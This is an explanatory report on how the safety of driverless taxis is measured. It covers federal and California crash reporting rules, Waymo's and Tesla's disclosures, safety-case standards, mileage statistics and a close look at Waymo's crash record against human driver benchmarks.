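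The order applies to prototypes of automated driving systems even when a safety driver is aboard. Tesla therefore had to report its Austin crashes under the automated-driving category, which covers more minor crashes than the Level 2 category, while monitors were still in the cars. The right category for Bay Area crashes is less clear, because Tesla describes those rides as supervised and California treats the cars as conventionally driven. If Tesla also classifies them as Level 2 for NHTSA, a minor collision that it must report in Austin may never appear in the federal data if it happens in San Francisco. Companies have put crashes in the wrong category before, as NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* acknowledges.

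### What changed in 2025

Before June 2025, a company had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to the hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. It then had ten days to file an update. Now it has five days to file the first report and updates it only when it learns something new. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) says the agency changed the rule because the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Companies also tended to call NHTSA directly about the most serious crashes.

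The $1,000 threshold matters more for comparing crash records. Companies previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor. The new rule no longer requires them to report some minor crashes in which another car hits a robotaxi, so a company with a steady crash rate would appear to improve in June 2025. Comparisons of Waymo's totals before and after that date are therefore unreliable, although counts of injury crashes should be much less affected. Tesla's robotaxi service has operated entirely under the new rule.

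NHTSA also stopped requiring different companies to report the same crash, unless they have different information. It ended the monthly reports that companies had to file even when they had no crashes. It expects the changes to cut paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

### What the companies can withhold

NHTSA publishes the crash reports about once a month, largely as the companies wrote them. It removes the exact date and part of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy. A company can ask it to hide three other fields as confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened.

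The narrative is the most valuable of the three. Without it, a reader may learn that a robotaxi hit a fixed object on a city street in a given month, but not whether it swerved to avoid a child or just backed into a post.

Tesla marked the narratives of its first robotaxi crashes confidential, while Waymo left its narratives readable. NHTSA tells companies to bracket only the specific words they want to protect. However, it withholds everything a company has properly claimed as confidential until its chief counsel rules, so a broad claim can hide a whole narrative for months. Tesla stopped withholding the narratives in 2026, which allowed closer checks, such as Motorhead's count of crashes that happened while a remote operator was driving.

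The biggest gap in the data is that NHTSA doesn't ask companies for miles driven or fleet sizes. A company with 50 crash reports could be far safer than one with ten if it drove a hundred times as far. NHTSA warns about this on its page.

The reports are also reliable only if the companies comply. NHTSA is investigating why Tesla apparently failed to report crashes promptly, according to Condon. Late reports would make Tesla's recent record look better than it was until the missing crashes were added. Robotaxis should be easier to track than privately owned cars, because the company running them has their sensor data and can inspect them after every shift.

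### California's reports

California's testing rules require a company to report any collision that causes injury or property damage within ten days, even if the damage is under $1,000. These reports can therefore include small bumps that a company no longer has to report to NHTSA. Since July 2026, California police have also been able to send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic law. Previously, they had no one to ticket because the car had no driver.

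The CPUC's quarterly reports are more useful for comparing services because they include mileage, which the federal data lack. Waymo must report its trips, miles with and without passengers, and stops involving remote assistance. Since more than half of Waymo's cars are in California, these reports cover a large part of its service.

Tesla's Bay Area rides don't appear in those reports because the CPUC classes them as conventional driving. The official mileage data therefore cover none of Tesla's robotaxi service, with or without drivers. Any crash rate for its driverless cars has to be calculated from the crashes Tesla must report and mileage figures it releases voluntarily.

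| Evidence | Waymo | Tesla | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| State review before paid driverless rides | Yes | No | California |
| Company statement that its driverless cars meet state conditions | Yes | Yes | Texas, since May 2026 |
| Public list of registered cars | Yes | Yes | Texas |
| Quarterly trips, total miles and empty miles | Yes | No | California |
| Remote assistance stops | Yes | No | California |
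| Collision reports to the state | Yes, for test cars | None for its ride service | California |
| Federal crash reports | Yes | Yes, though perhaps only serious crashes in the Bay Area | All states |
| Crash narratives | Yes | Withheld at first, public since 2026 | All states |
| Miles outside California | Company totals | Company totals, without clear definitions | All other states served |
| Permit or trip records from the state | None | None | Florida |
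| Proof that a car without a wheel or pedals meets federal standards | Not needed | Filed with NHTSA, but confidential | Federal |

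## What would show that a driverless taxi is safe enough?

No American law or regulator specifies how safe a robotaxi must be before it carries the public. Engineers and companies mostly work with three standards: the car should crash less than human drivers do, it should pose no unreasonable risk, and its maker should be able to defend its safety in a written argument called a safety case. Crash statistics alone take a very long time to show that a car is safe enough, because a company needs about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars kill people no more often than American drivers do. Waymo has driven farther than that, while Tesla had driven nearly two million unsupervised miles by the end of September 2026.

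### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Engineers say a car has a *positive risk balance* if it does less harm than human drivers would over comparable miles. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), by engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen, traces the idea to a German government ethics commission, which concluded in 2017 that licensing automated cars was unjustifiable unless they were expected to bring at least some reduction in harm.

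People disagree about how large the reduction should be. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 report that popularized the idea of deploying the cars once they are 10 percent safer than human drivers, because waiting longer would lead to more deaths. They also cite a 2018 study that found people might tolerate cars four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only cars a hundred times as safe. Fortune (2026) pointed to evidence that people hold self-driving cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

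Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames part of this caution on drivers' belief that they are better than average. He argues that the caution is delaying cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. That is a good argument for accepting a modest improvement in safety, provided there is evidence of one.

### Absence of unreasonable risk

Two of carmakers' engineering standards use a different test, the avoidance of unreasonable risk, which is central to both according to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). ISO 26262 covers hazards from electronics that fail, and SOTIF covers hazards from equipment that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that cannot see through glare. NHTSA applies a similar idea when it acts against a defect that poses "an unreasonable risk to safety", as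 *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes.

A car can pass the first test and fail this one. Koopman and Widen imagine robotaxis that cut pedestrian deaths by 90 percent but cause every remaining death by rolling through stop signs. These cars have a positive risk balance, but a regulator would still have good reason to recall them because the company could fix the fault. This standard's weakness is that it sets no numerical limit, so someone has to judge which risks are reasonable.

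### The safety case

*Building a credible case for safety*, by Favaro, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, describes a safety case as a company's explanation, with evidence, of how it decided that its car was safe enough to drive without a human. A safety case breaks a large claim into smaller ones that people can check. The main claim might be that a car is acceptably safe on the streets of Austin at up to 45 mph. One supporting claim might be that it can stop safely after losing a camera, and the evidence might be tests in which engineers switched cameras off. A critic can then challenge a specific step, for example by pointing out that nobody ran the tests at night.

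UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped write, tells companies what a safety case should address. It does not set a maximum crash rate, and following it is voluntary in the United States.

The standard has mentioned wildfires since its first edition in 2020. Years later, according to Koopman's *Robotaxi Scaling Is Just Beginning*, a Waymo carrying a passenger could not handle a road closure caused by a grass fire in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a police officer had to get in and move it. A list of foreseeable hazards is useful, but someone still has to check that the car can handle them. Companies write their own safety cases and may overlook a hazard or accept weak evidence, so a case is worth much more if outsiders can examine it.

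### What Waymo and Tesla have published

Waymo has published twelve criteria for approving a new release. Waymo (2025) said that no other self-driving company had shared this level of detail about its safety processes. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Waymo employees, describes each criterion. The table shows nine of them.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
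|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faulty parts, inadequate design and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How hard an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to each requirement |
| Collision avoidance | How the software responds when another road user creates a conflict |
| Predicted collision risk | Crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
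| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | How reliably the car obeys traffic law |
| Vulnerable road users | Behavior near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often engineers find new ones |

Waymo tests collision avoidance by comparing its software with a model of a driver who is sober and always looking at the hazard. This is a harder test than matching average drivers, some of whom are drunk or looking at a phone. To predict collision risk, Waymo combines real crashes and near misses with simulations of how other events could have turned out. This gives it far more data than crashes alone, but the accuracy of the prediction depends on how realistic the simulations are.

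Favarò and colleagues say that no single method is enough and that nobody can yet combine all the risks into one number. They treat a release as a specific combination of car, software, operating conditions, location and fleet size. So by Waymo's own reasoning, a record from Phoenix does not automatically justify a larger fleet in Denver. After a launch, Waymo checks its predictions against what happens on the road.

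The paper doesn't set minimum scores. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure and then set minimum benchmarks together. As a result, outsiders know what Waymo examines, but not what score a release needs or how past releases scored.

Tesla does not appear to have published release criteria or a safety case for its robotaxis. It has mostly published mileage totals and brief statements. According to Compton, Elluswamy said in July 2026 that the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles without a "notable" safety incident, and that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Tesla did not define "notable", and 380,000 miles is a short distance for crash statistics. The company may well have strict internal criteria, and its slow removal of safety monitors suggests that it was applying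 some kind of test, but outsiders cannot tell what the test was.

### Why an average can mislead

Koopman accepts that robotaxis should crash less than human drivers do. He and Widen call this necessary but not sufficient for public acceptance, and they give several reasons not to rely on a single average.

The average human driver is hard to define. National figures include snow, drunk drivers, dangerous rural roads and cars about 12 years old, while a robotaxi may be a new car with excellent brakes that works in fair weather on city streets. Koopman and Widen report that in Pennsylvania the death rate per mile on the most dangerous type of road is about five times the rate on the safest. That difference is as large as the improvement that people in the 2018 study said they might tolerate. Researchers can correct for much of this in a human benchmark, but each correction depends on data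 that may be poor.

New safety equipment can also make bad software look good. Suppose robotaxis have 10 percent fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because they have automatic emergency braking and many older cars do not. Their software might still drive worse than a person would in the same vehicle. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Passengers may not mind, since they are safer either way, but crediting the software would be misleading.

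An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubted that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save a net 900 lives. Koopman and Widen expect similar objections if crashes fall overall but rise for children or disabled people.

Koopman also criticizes how the cars behave when nobody gets hurt. In *Five Rules of the Road for Automated Vehicle Success*, Yoshida and Koopman argue that the public wants "careful and competent" drivers. A robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child doesn't affect the injury statistics, but a human driver who did the same would be in serious trouble. Such mistakes are also useful early warnings because they happen far more often than the deaths they could cause.

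One reader of Koopman's essay on scaling objected that Koopman counted every odd thing a robotaxi did but treated the human drivers it replaced as harmless. Human drivers also block streets and run red lights, and the reader mentioned assaults by ride-hailing drivers. This is a fair objection to judging the cars by viral videos. A fair comparison would count the same misbehavior in human drivers, which is difficult because nobody records most of it.

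*Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (2026) also points out that empty miles lower the number of injury crashes per mile, because a car with nobody inside has no occupants to injure. In the third quarter, almost half of Waymo's miles in California were empty. The reduction in injuries is real, but a company could improve its rate by sending out more empty cars, without making passengers any safer.

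### How many miles without a death

Deaths are rare, so even a dangerous fleet can go a long way without one. A Poisson process, the standard model for rare events that happen independently at a steady rate, shows how far a fleet must go before a clean record means much. Let λ be the true number of deaths per mile and n the number of miles driven:

Chance of no deaths in n miles = e^(−λn)

Setting e^(−λn) = 0.05 gives λ = −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

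If the true death rate per mile were higher than 3/n, a fleet would have less than a 5 percent chance of driving n miles without a death. Statisticians therefore call 3/n the 95 percent upper limit on the rate.

American drivers have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. For the upper limit on a robotaxi fleet's death rate to be that low, the fleet must drive 250 million miles (3 ÷ 0.000000012) without a death. Koopman and Widen use an older, higher figure, one death per 74 million miles, which would lower the requirement to 222 million.

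Any deaths raise the requirement:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate no worse than 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 250 million |
| 1 | 395 million |
| 2 | 525 million |
| 3 | 646 million |

It takes even longer to prove a small improvement. If a robotaxi were five times as safe as a human driver, about 400 million miles would usually be enough to show that it was safer at all. If it were 10 percent safer, it would need around 20 billion. A company that adopts the 10 percent standard would therefore need many years to verify from deaths that it had met it.

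In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organization RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to travel hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to show how reliably they avoid deaths and injuries. Test fleets of the time would have needed decades or centuries to drive that far, so the two concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before their release.

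Fleets have since grown much larger. Waymo was driving 6 million miles a week in late November, a pace that covers 250 million miles in less than ten months. But Waymo drove most of its miles while it was already carrying the public, so the report's conclusion about evidence *before* release still holds. Companies have to base the decision to release on other evidence, such as simulation, closed-course tests and driving with safety staff aboard.

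Waymo has driven 300 million miles, enough for its death count to be informative. Yoshida and Koopman still say the industry is hundreds of millions of miles from knowing whether robotaxis save lives. They would be right if, for example, the human death rate on the streets Waymo uses were half the national rate, because Waymo would then need 500 million miles without a death. They also doubt that miles driven with old software should count.

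### What two million miles can show

If nobody died in the nearly two million unsupervised miles that 苏 reported for Tesla, the upper limit on the death rate is 3 ÷ 2 million, or 150 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 125 times the human rate. A typical human driver would have about a 98 percent chance of covering the same distance without killing anyone, and software ten times as deadly would still have a 79 percent chance.

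Two million miles without a death should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose that, before the first ride, earlier evidence has made an engineer 90 percent confident that the software is as safe as a human driver, with a 10 percent chance that it is ten times as deadly. After two million miles without a death, the engineer should be about 92 percent confident. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, a safety researcher made the same general point about Kalra and Paddock's calculation, that what a clean record proves depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

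Injuries are much more common than deaths, so two million miles of driving provides better evidence about injuries. Human drivers have about one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, or two per million, according to NHTSA data cited by Electrek. In recent national counts, a little under 30 percent of police-reported crashes injured someone. That gives roughly 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 1.8 million miles. To show that its rate is no worse, a company would need to drive about 5.4 million miles (3 ÷ 0.56) without an injury crash.

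Over two million miles, human drivers would be expected to have about 1.1 injury crashes.

| Injury crashes in two million miles | What the record would show |
|---|---|
| 0 | The rate is probably less than 2.7 times the human one |
| 1 to 3 | Little, because both good and bad software could produce this |
| 4 or more | The software is probably worse, since human drivers would do this badly less than 3 percent of the time |

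Two million miles could thus show that a system is bad but could not prove that a good one is as safe as a human driver. Tesla's crash reports to NHTSA determine which row applies.

The 10 million "autonomous" miles that Tesla announced on December 2 may include supervised ones, as Kothari noted. If they don't, Tesla could have had one injury crash and still shown a rate no worse than the human one. If they include the 2.1 million supervised paid miles driven by July, Tesla could show this only if it had no injury crashes. Even a perfect list of crashes would therefore not settle whether Tesla has met this standard without knowing how many of the miles were supervised.

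The definition of a crash matters even more. In a July 2026 study, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, put human drivers at 4.06 crashes per million miles and Waymo at 1.28, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). At the human rate, two million miles would bring about eight crashes. A robotaxi company with three or fewer over that distance could show that it was no worse than human drivers, but only if it counted crashes exactly as the study did. Robotaxi companies report small bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police, so comparing their totals with police-reported crashes makes robotaxis look worse than they are.

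### New software, new cities and easy roads

The 3/n formula assumes that the crash rate stays the same throughout the n miles. Robotaxi companies keep changing things that affect it.

Software updates are the hardest change to account for. Yoshida and Koopman say that a major update tends to invalidate the miles driven before it. Applying this strictly would make the death calculation almost impossible. If Waymo released a major update every eight weeks, it would drive about 48 million miles on each version, less than a fifth of the 250 million it needs. Ignoring updates isn't safe either, because a faulty one reaches every car. Koopman and Widen warn that it could cause a cluster of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

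Miles driven with an earlier version still count as evidence if a company can show that the new version is at least as good. Waymo's criteria include this comparison, but Waymo doesn't publish the results. Tesla's earlier miles are harder to apply to its current service. In July its robotaxis were still running early builds of its next major software version, and it has since introduced a different vehicle. Tesla announced its first million unsupervised miles on September 3 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), the day the Cybercab began carrying the public. Those miles are therefore better evidence about the Model Y than about the Cybercab.

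Streets, weather and the habits of other drivers vary by city. The Insurance Institute found that Waymo crashed 68 percent less than human drivers overall, but that reduction did not hold in Austin, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026). Some variation is likely even if the software performs equally well everywhere, because a single city has fewer miles and so a less certain crash rate. The Austin result is still a reason to look at cities separately.

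A larger fleet also encounters stranger situations, and Koopman expects new problems to appear each time a fleet grows tenfold. A situation that occurs once in 10 million miles would turn up about every nine months at Tesla's September pace of 250,000 miles a week, and roughly every 12 days at Waymo's November pace. Waymo's cars have already encountered many of these situations, but Koopman points out in a reply to a reader that Waymo's results, even if correct, do not apply to other companies.

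A robotaxi's crash rate can change with the roads it drives on, even if its software stays the same. Suppose a car crashes once every million miles on quiet streets and five times every million miles on busy ones. If 90 percent of its miles are on quiet streets, it averages 1.4 crashes per million miles. If the company expands downtown and the split becomes half and half, the average rises to 3. Tesla's early miles in the outlying neighborhoods of Houston and Florida may therefore be a poor guide to how its cars will do in busier areas. Adjusting for this would require Tesla's miles by city, road type and software version, but Tesla publishes only a total.

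## What does Waymo's crash record show?

Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars are in about 80 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's staff and researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached almost the same figure by different methods. The reduction in serious injuries looks larger, but that estimate is based on three Waymo crashes. Deaths are too rare so far to show whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers.

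### The newest figures

On its Safety Impact page, Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance. The newest release, announced on September 24, 2026, covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no human driver through the end of June. It includes Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo leaves out its other cities until they have enough miles for a comparison.

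| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |

The crash counts here are calculated from the percentages and numbers of avoided crashes that Waymo publishes. Waymo shows its own confidence intervals as error bars on charts. The intervals here come from applying the same kind of Poisson calculation to the counts. They show how much chance alone could have changed the result, and they treat the human crash rate as exact, which is nearly true because it is based on billions of miles.

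Waymo's reported crash reductions have barely changed as its mileage has grown. Over 170.7 million miles through December 2025, Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious-injury crashes, 83 percent fewer airbag-deployment crashes and 82 percent fewer crashes with any injury. Over 220 million miles through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported reductions of 94, 82 and 82 percent, respectively.

The results by area vary more:

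| Area | Million miles | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's crash rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human benchmark varies much more. So most of the difference between a 65 percent reduction and a 90 percent reduction comes from the estimate of how often human drivers crash.

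### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo's researchers start with state records of police-reported crashes and government estimates of how far people drive. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They also use only the counties where Waymo operates, because a national average would be misleading. On surface streets, drivers in Memphis are in fatal crashes 8.4 times as often per mile as drivers in Boston, according to Waymo research reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026).

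They then count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its cars is involved, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. The common figure of one crash every 500,000 miles is a rate of crashes, so any fleet compared with it looks nearly twice as bad as it should.

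Waymo then adjusts the human crash rate for location, because a taxi spends more of its time on busy streets than most cars do. For example, if human drivers crash six times per million miles downtown and twice in the suburbs, and do 20 percent of their driving downtown, they average 2.8 crashes per million miles. The fair benchmark for a taxi that does 70 percent of its driving downtown is 4.8. Waymo does this calculation with a fine grid of map cells, weighting each cell's human crash rate by the miles Waymo's cars drove there.

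Waymo also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for crashes that never reach the police. A study for NHTSA estimated that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. It does not adjust the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, so any that drivers fail to report would make the human record look better than it is.

Some of Waymo's crashes must also be excluded from the comparison, since federal reports include many trivial contacts. In 41 percent of Waymo's reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Counting only crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment removes most of these. Waymo also excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was legally parked, because police data don't count vehicles in those situations. As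 a result, a robotaxi that made two other cars swerve into each other would not appear in the comparison, and neither would a human driver who did the same.

### One outcome worked through

The injury figure shows how the steps fit together. Working back from Waymo's published benchmark gives these numbers:

- Waymo's rate: 183 crashes ÷ 271.3 million miles = 0.67 per million miles
- Human rate in police records, matched by place: about 2.56 per million miles
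- Human rate with unreported crashes added: 2.56 ÷ 0.68 = 3.77 per million miles
- Crashes expected of human drivers over 271.3 million miles: about 1,024
- Reduction: (1,024 − 183) ÷ 1,024 = 82 percent

The 183 injury crashes are consistent with a true average of about 157 to 212 over that distance. That range is 15 to 21 percent of the human level of 1,024, a reduction of 79 to 85 percent, as shown in the table.

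### The studies behind the figures

Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues first used this approach in *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, which covered 7.1 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles through October 2023. They found 80 percent fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes of all kinds. In 2025 largely the same team extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles, enough to divide the crashes into 11 types. Waymo had 48 injury crashes over that distance, 18 with an airbag deployment and two with a serious injury, according to Electrek (2025). The journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* published both papers after peer review.

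The 55 percent reduction is much smaller than the others. Waymo still publishes comparisons for police-reported crashes, but in its downloadable files rather than its main charts. It argues that injuries matter more than dents and that records of minor crashes are less reliable. Both points are sound, but the choice also means that the main charts show the outcomes most favorable to Waymo.

Waymo's injury crash rate has been lower in its more recent driving, which helps in judging whether its newer software has held up. It had 48 injury crashes in its first 56.7 million miles, or 0.85 per million, and about 135 in the next 214.6 million, or 0.63 per million. The later period accounts for nearly four-fifths of the 271.3 million total.

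Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, has studied the same question with Waymo using liability claims, which are demands that a car's insurer pay for damage or injuries to other people. These claims don't depend on a police report, and they reflect blame more closely than crash counts do. Over the first 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76 percent fewer property-damage claims than human drivers and no bodily-injury claims.

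*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a second study, which covered 25.3 million miles and compared Waymo with human drivers in the same zip codes. Waymo's property-damage claims were 88 percent lower and its bodily-injury claims 92 percent lower. Compared with people driving cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so newer cars explain only a small part of Waymo's advantage. This is relevant to Koopman and Widen's concern that new safety equipment can make weak software look better than it is.

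### A count from outside Waymo

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made their own comparison for the Insurance Institute in *Rise of the machines*, starting with 1,692 federal reports that robotaxi companies filed from July 2021 through December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with a person driving, or weren't real crashes, such as a parking gate's arm touching a car. That left 736.

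Three researchers judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and didn't belong to a well-known company. At least two had to agree; otherwise, all three discussed the case. Counting doubtful cases, 159 crashes met this standard. Waymo's driverless cars were in 64 of them, during 50 million miles of driving.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
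|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60 to 75% |
| Injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68 to 89% |

Waymo's staff correct for unreported crashes by adding them to the human total, while Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute remove from Waymo's total the crashes that a person would not have reported. Their results for injuries, 82 and 81 percent, are so close that neither correction is likely to explain Waymo's advantage.

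Judging crashes from short written narratives is subjective, but the researchers could check their judgments against police involvement, which the federal reports noted in 68 percent of the crashes judged reportable and 16 percent of those rejected.

Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3 percent higher than that of human drivers. That figure is based on two crashes in 555,000 miles, a distance over which human drivers would have had about 1.9. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there through June 2026, with 84 percent fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

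### How much the objections change

Waymo employees wrote the company's studies and chose the benchmark, but the data are public, so anyone can repeat the calculations. The Insurance Institute's result is the best answer to the charge of bias, though it isn't fully independent. Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash narratives, and Teoh and Kidd had earlier worked with Waymo staff on a checklist for this kind of research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't need mileage because it compares the mix of crash types, but this method can't show how often the cars crash.

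The most important choice is the benchmark for the Bay Area, which accounts for about 553 of the 1,024 injury crashes expected of human drivers, although only 30 percent of the miles were there. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles. Teoh and colleagues found 1.27 in police records for the whole San Francisco urban area, which includes Oakland. Adding unreported crashes would raise that to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap presumably comes from weighting the benchmark toward the busy streets where Waymo's cars drive. A higher rate is plausible there, but a more than threefold difference is a lot to attribute to one adjustment.

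In the Insurance Institute's study, Waymo's lead over human drivers in all police-reportable crashes was also smallest in San Francisco among the three larger cities, at 35 percent. Streetsblog USA (2026) noted that this may reflect inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable.

Empty cars are another concern because they have nobody inside to be hurt, which lowers the injury count. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in police-reportable crashes had no one aboard. Of the crashes with empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent for occupied cars. If crashes with empty cars had injured people as often as those with occupied cars, Waymo's injury total would have been about 39 percent higher. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not a car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This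 is a strong reply, and the table below shows that empty cars have a limited effect on injuries.

| Change to Waymo's comparison | Waymo injury crashes | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 183 | 696 | 74% |
| Empty cars treated as if occupied | 254 | 1,024 | 75% |
| Both of these | 254 | 696 | 64% |
| Police-reported rate for whole urban areas, from Teoh and colleagues | 183 | 404 | 55% |
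| That rate, with empty cars treated as if occupied | 254 | 404 | 37% |

The last two rows are biased against Waymo because they include minor injuries that a human driver might never report and compare city-center taxis with people driving through suburbs. Waymo still does better in every row.

Waymo's freeway miles probably have little effect on its comparison with human drivers. People crash less per mile on freeways, and both Waymo and the Insurance Institute leave freeways out of the human figures, so including Waymo's freeway miles would make it look better. Waymo's cars used freeways for some months before June 2026, but Waymo describes those miles as limited. If 5 percent of the 271.3 million miles were on freeways and had no crashes, excluding them would lower the reduction in injuries from 82 to 81 percent.

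On the other hand, the benchmark probably understates the risk human drivers would face on Waymo's schedule. Crash rates rise late at night, and Waymo's fleet drives about four times as large a share of its miles overnight as the average person does, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages.

Critics also object to using the average driver as the standard, and Streetsblog USA called the human bar "way too low" in a headline. Waymo tests its software against a model of a sober, attentive driver, but it can't compare its crash rate with that of such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

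Professional drivers are a more practical benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used California filings to compare robotaxis with Uber's human drivers in San Francisco. Over about a million miles, Waymo had a lower crash rate than the Uber drivers, while Cruise, whose permits California later suspended, had a much higher one. Crash data can therefore show that a service crashes more often than human drivers, if the company's mileage is available.

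### Being in a crash and causing one

All these comparisons count crashes regardless of fault, for both Waymo and human drivers. The types of crash suggest that other drivers cause most of Waymo's crashes. The table shows the types with the most injury crashes.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hits another from behind | 169 | 88 |
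| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Follows an earlier collision | 55 | 23 |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 |

Waymo has almost eliminated single-vehicle crashes and crashes caused by misjudging an intersection. Nearly half of its remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. Teoh and colleagues found that in two-vehicle rear-end crashes, the Waymo was in front 13 times and behind twice. They judged that Waymo was the main contributor to five of its 64 crashes and possibly the main contributor to five more.

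Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found a similar pattern in 78 later crashes, from August 2025 to March 2026, that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. Both reviews depend on Waymo's accounts of what happened, though its cars record the scene.

Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would make its record look even better, but it would leave out crashes in which a robotaxi brakes for no good reason and is hit from behind without being legally at fault. Counting every crash that involves a Waymo would include them. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40 percent less often than they did human-driven cars. That estimate rests on only 13 such crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. There is no sign that Waymo's braking leads to collisions,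 but this sample can't rule out a small effect.

### California's count of every contact

California's quarterly reports provide a separate check on Waymo's crash record. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state, or 6.0 per million miles, in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 collisions in the second quarter, according to Hubbard. The third-quarter rate was the lowest in the seven quarters available. The second-quarter rate was about 10.3 per million, based on about 28.2 million miles driven in the state.

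These figures count any contact, however slight, so they can't be compared with the injury rates. Waymo's 6.0 is about 50 percent higher than human drivers' 4.06, but the human figure counts only police-reported crashes, and there is no human count that includes minor contacts.

California's crash reports can still be used to check Waymo's federal ones. In the Insurance Institute's sample, 64 of 372 incidents with driverless Waymos, or 17 percent, were possibly serious enough for a police report. Applying that share to California's figures gives about 1.8 police-reportable crashes per million miles in the second quarter and 1.0 in the third. The Insurance Institute's estimate of 1.28 lies between them, so the California reports don't suggest that Waymo is leaving crashes out of its federal ones.

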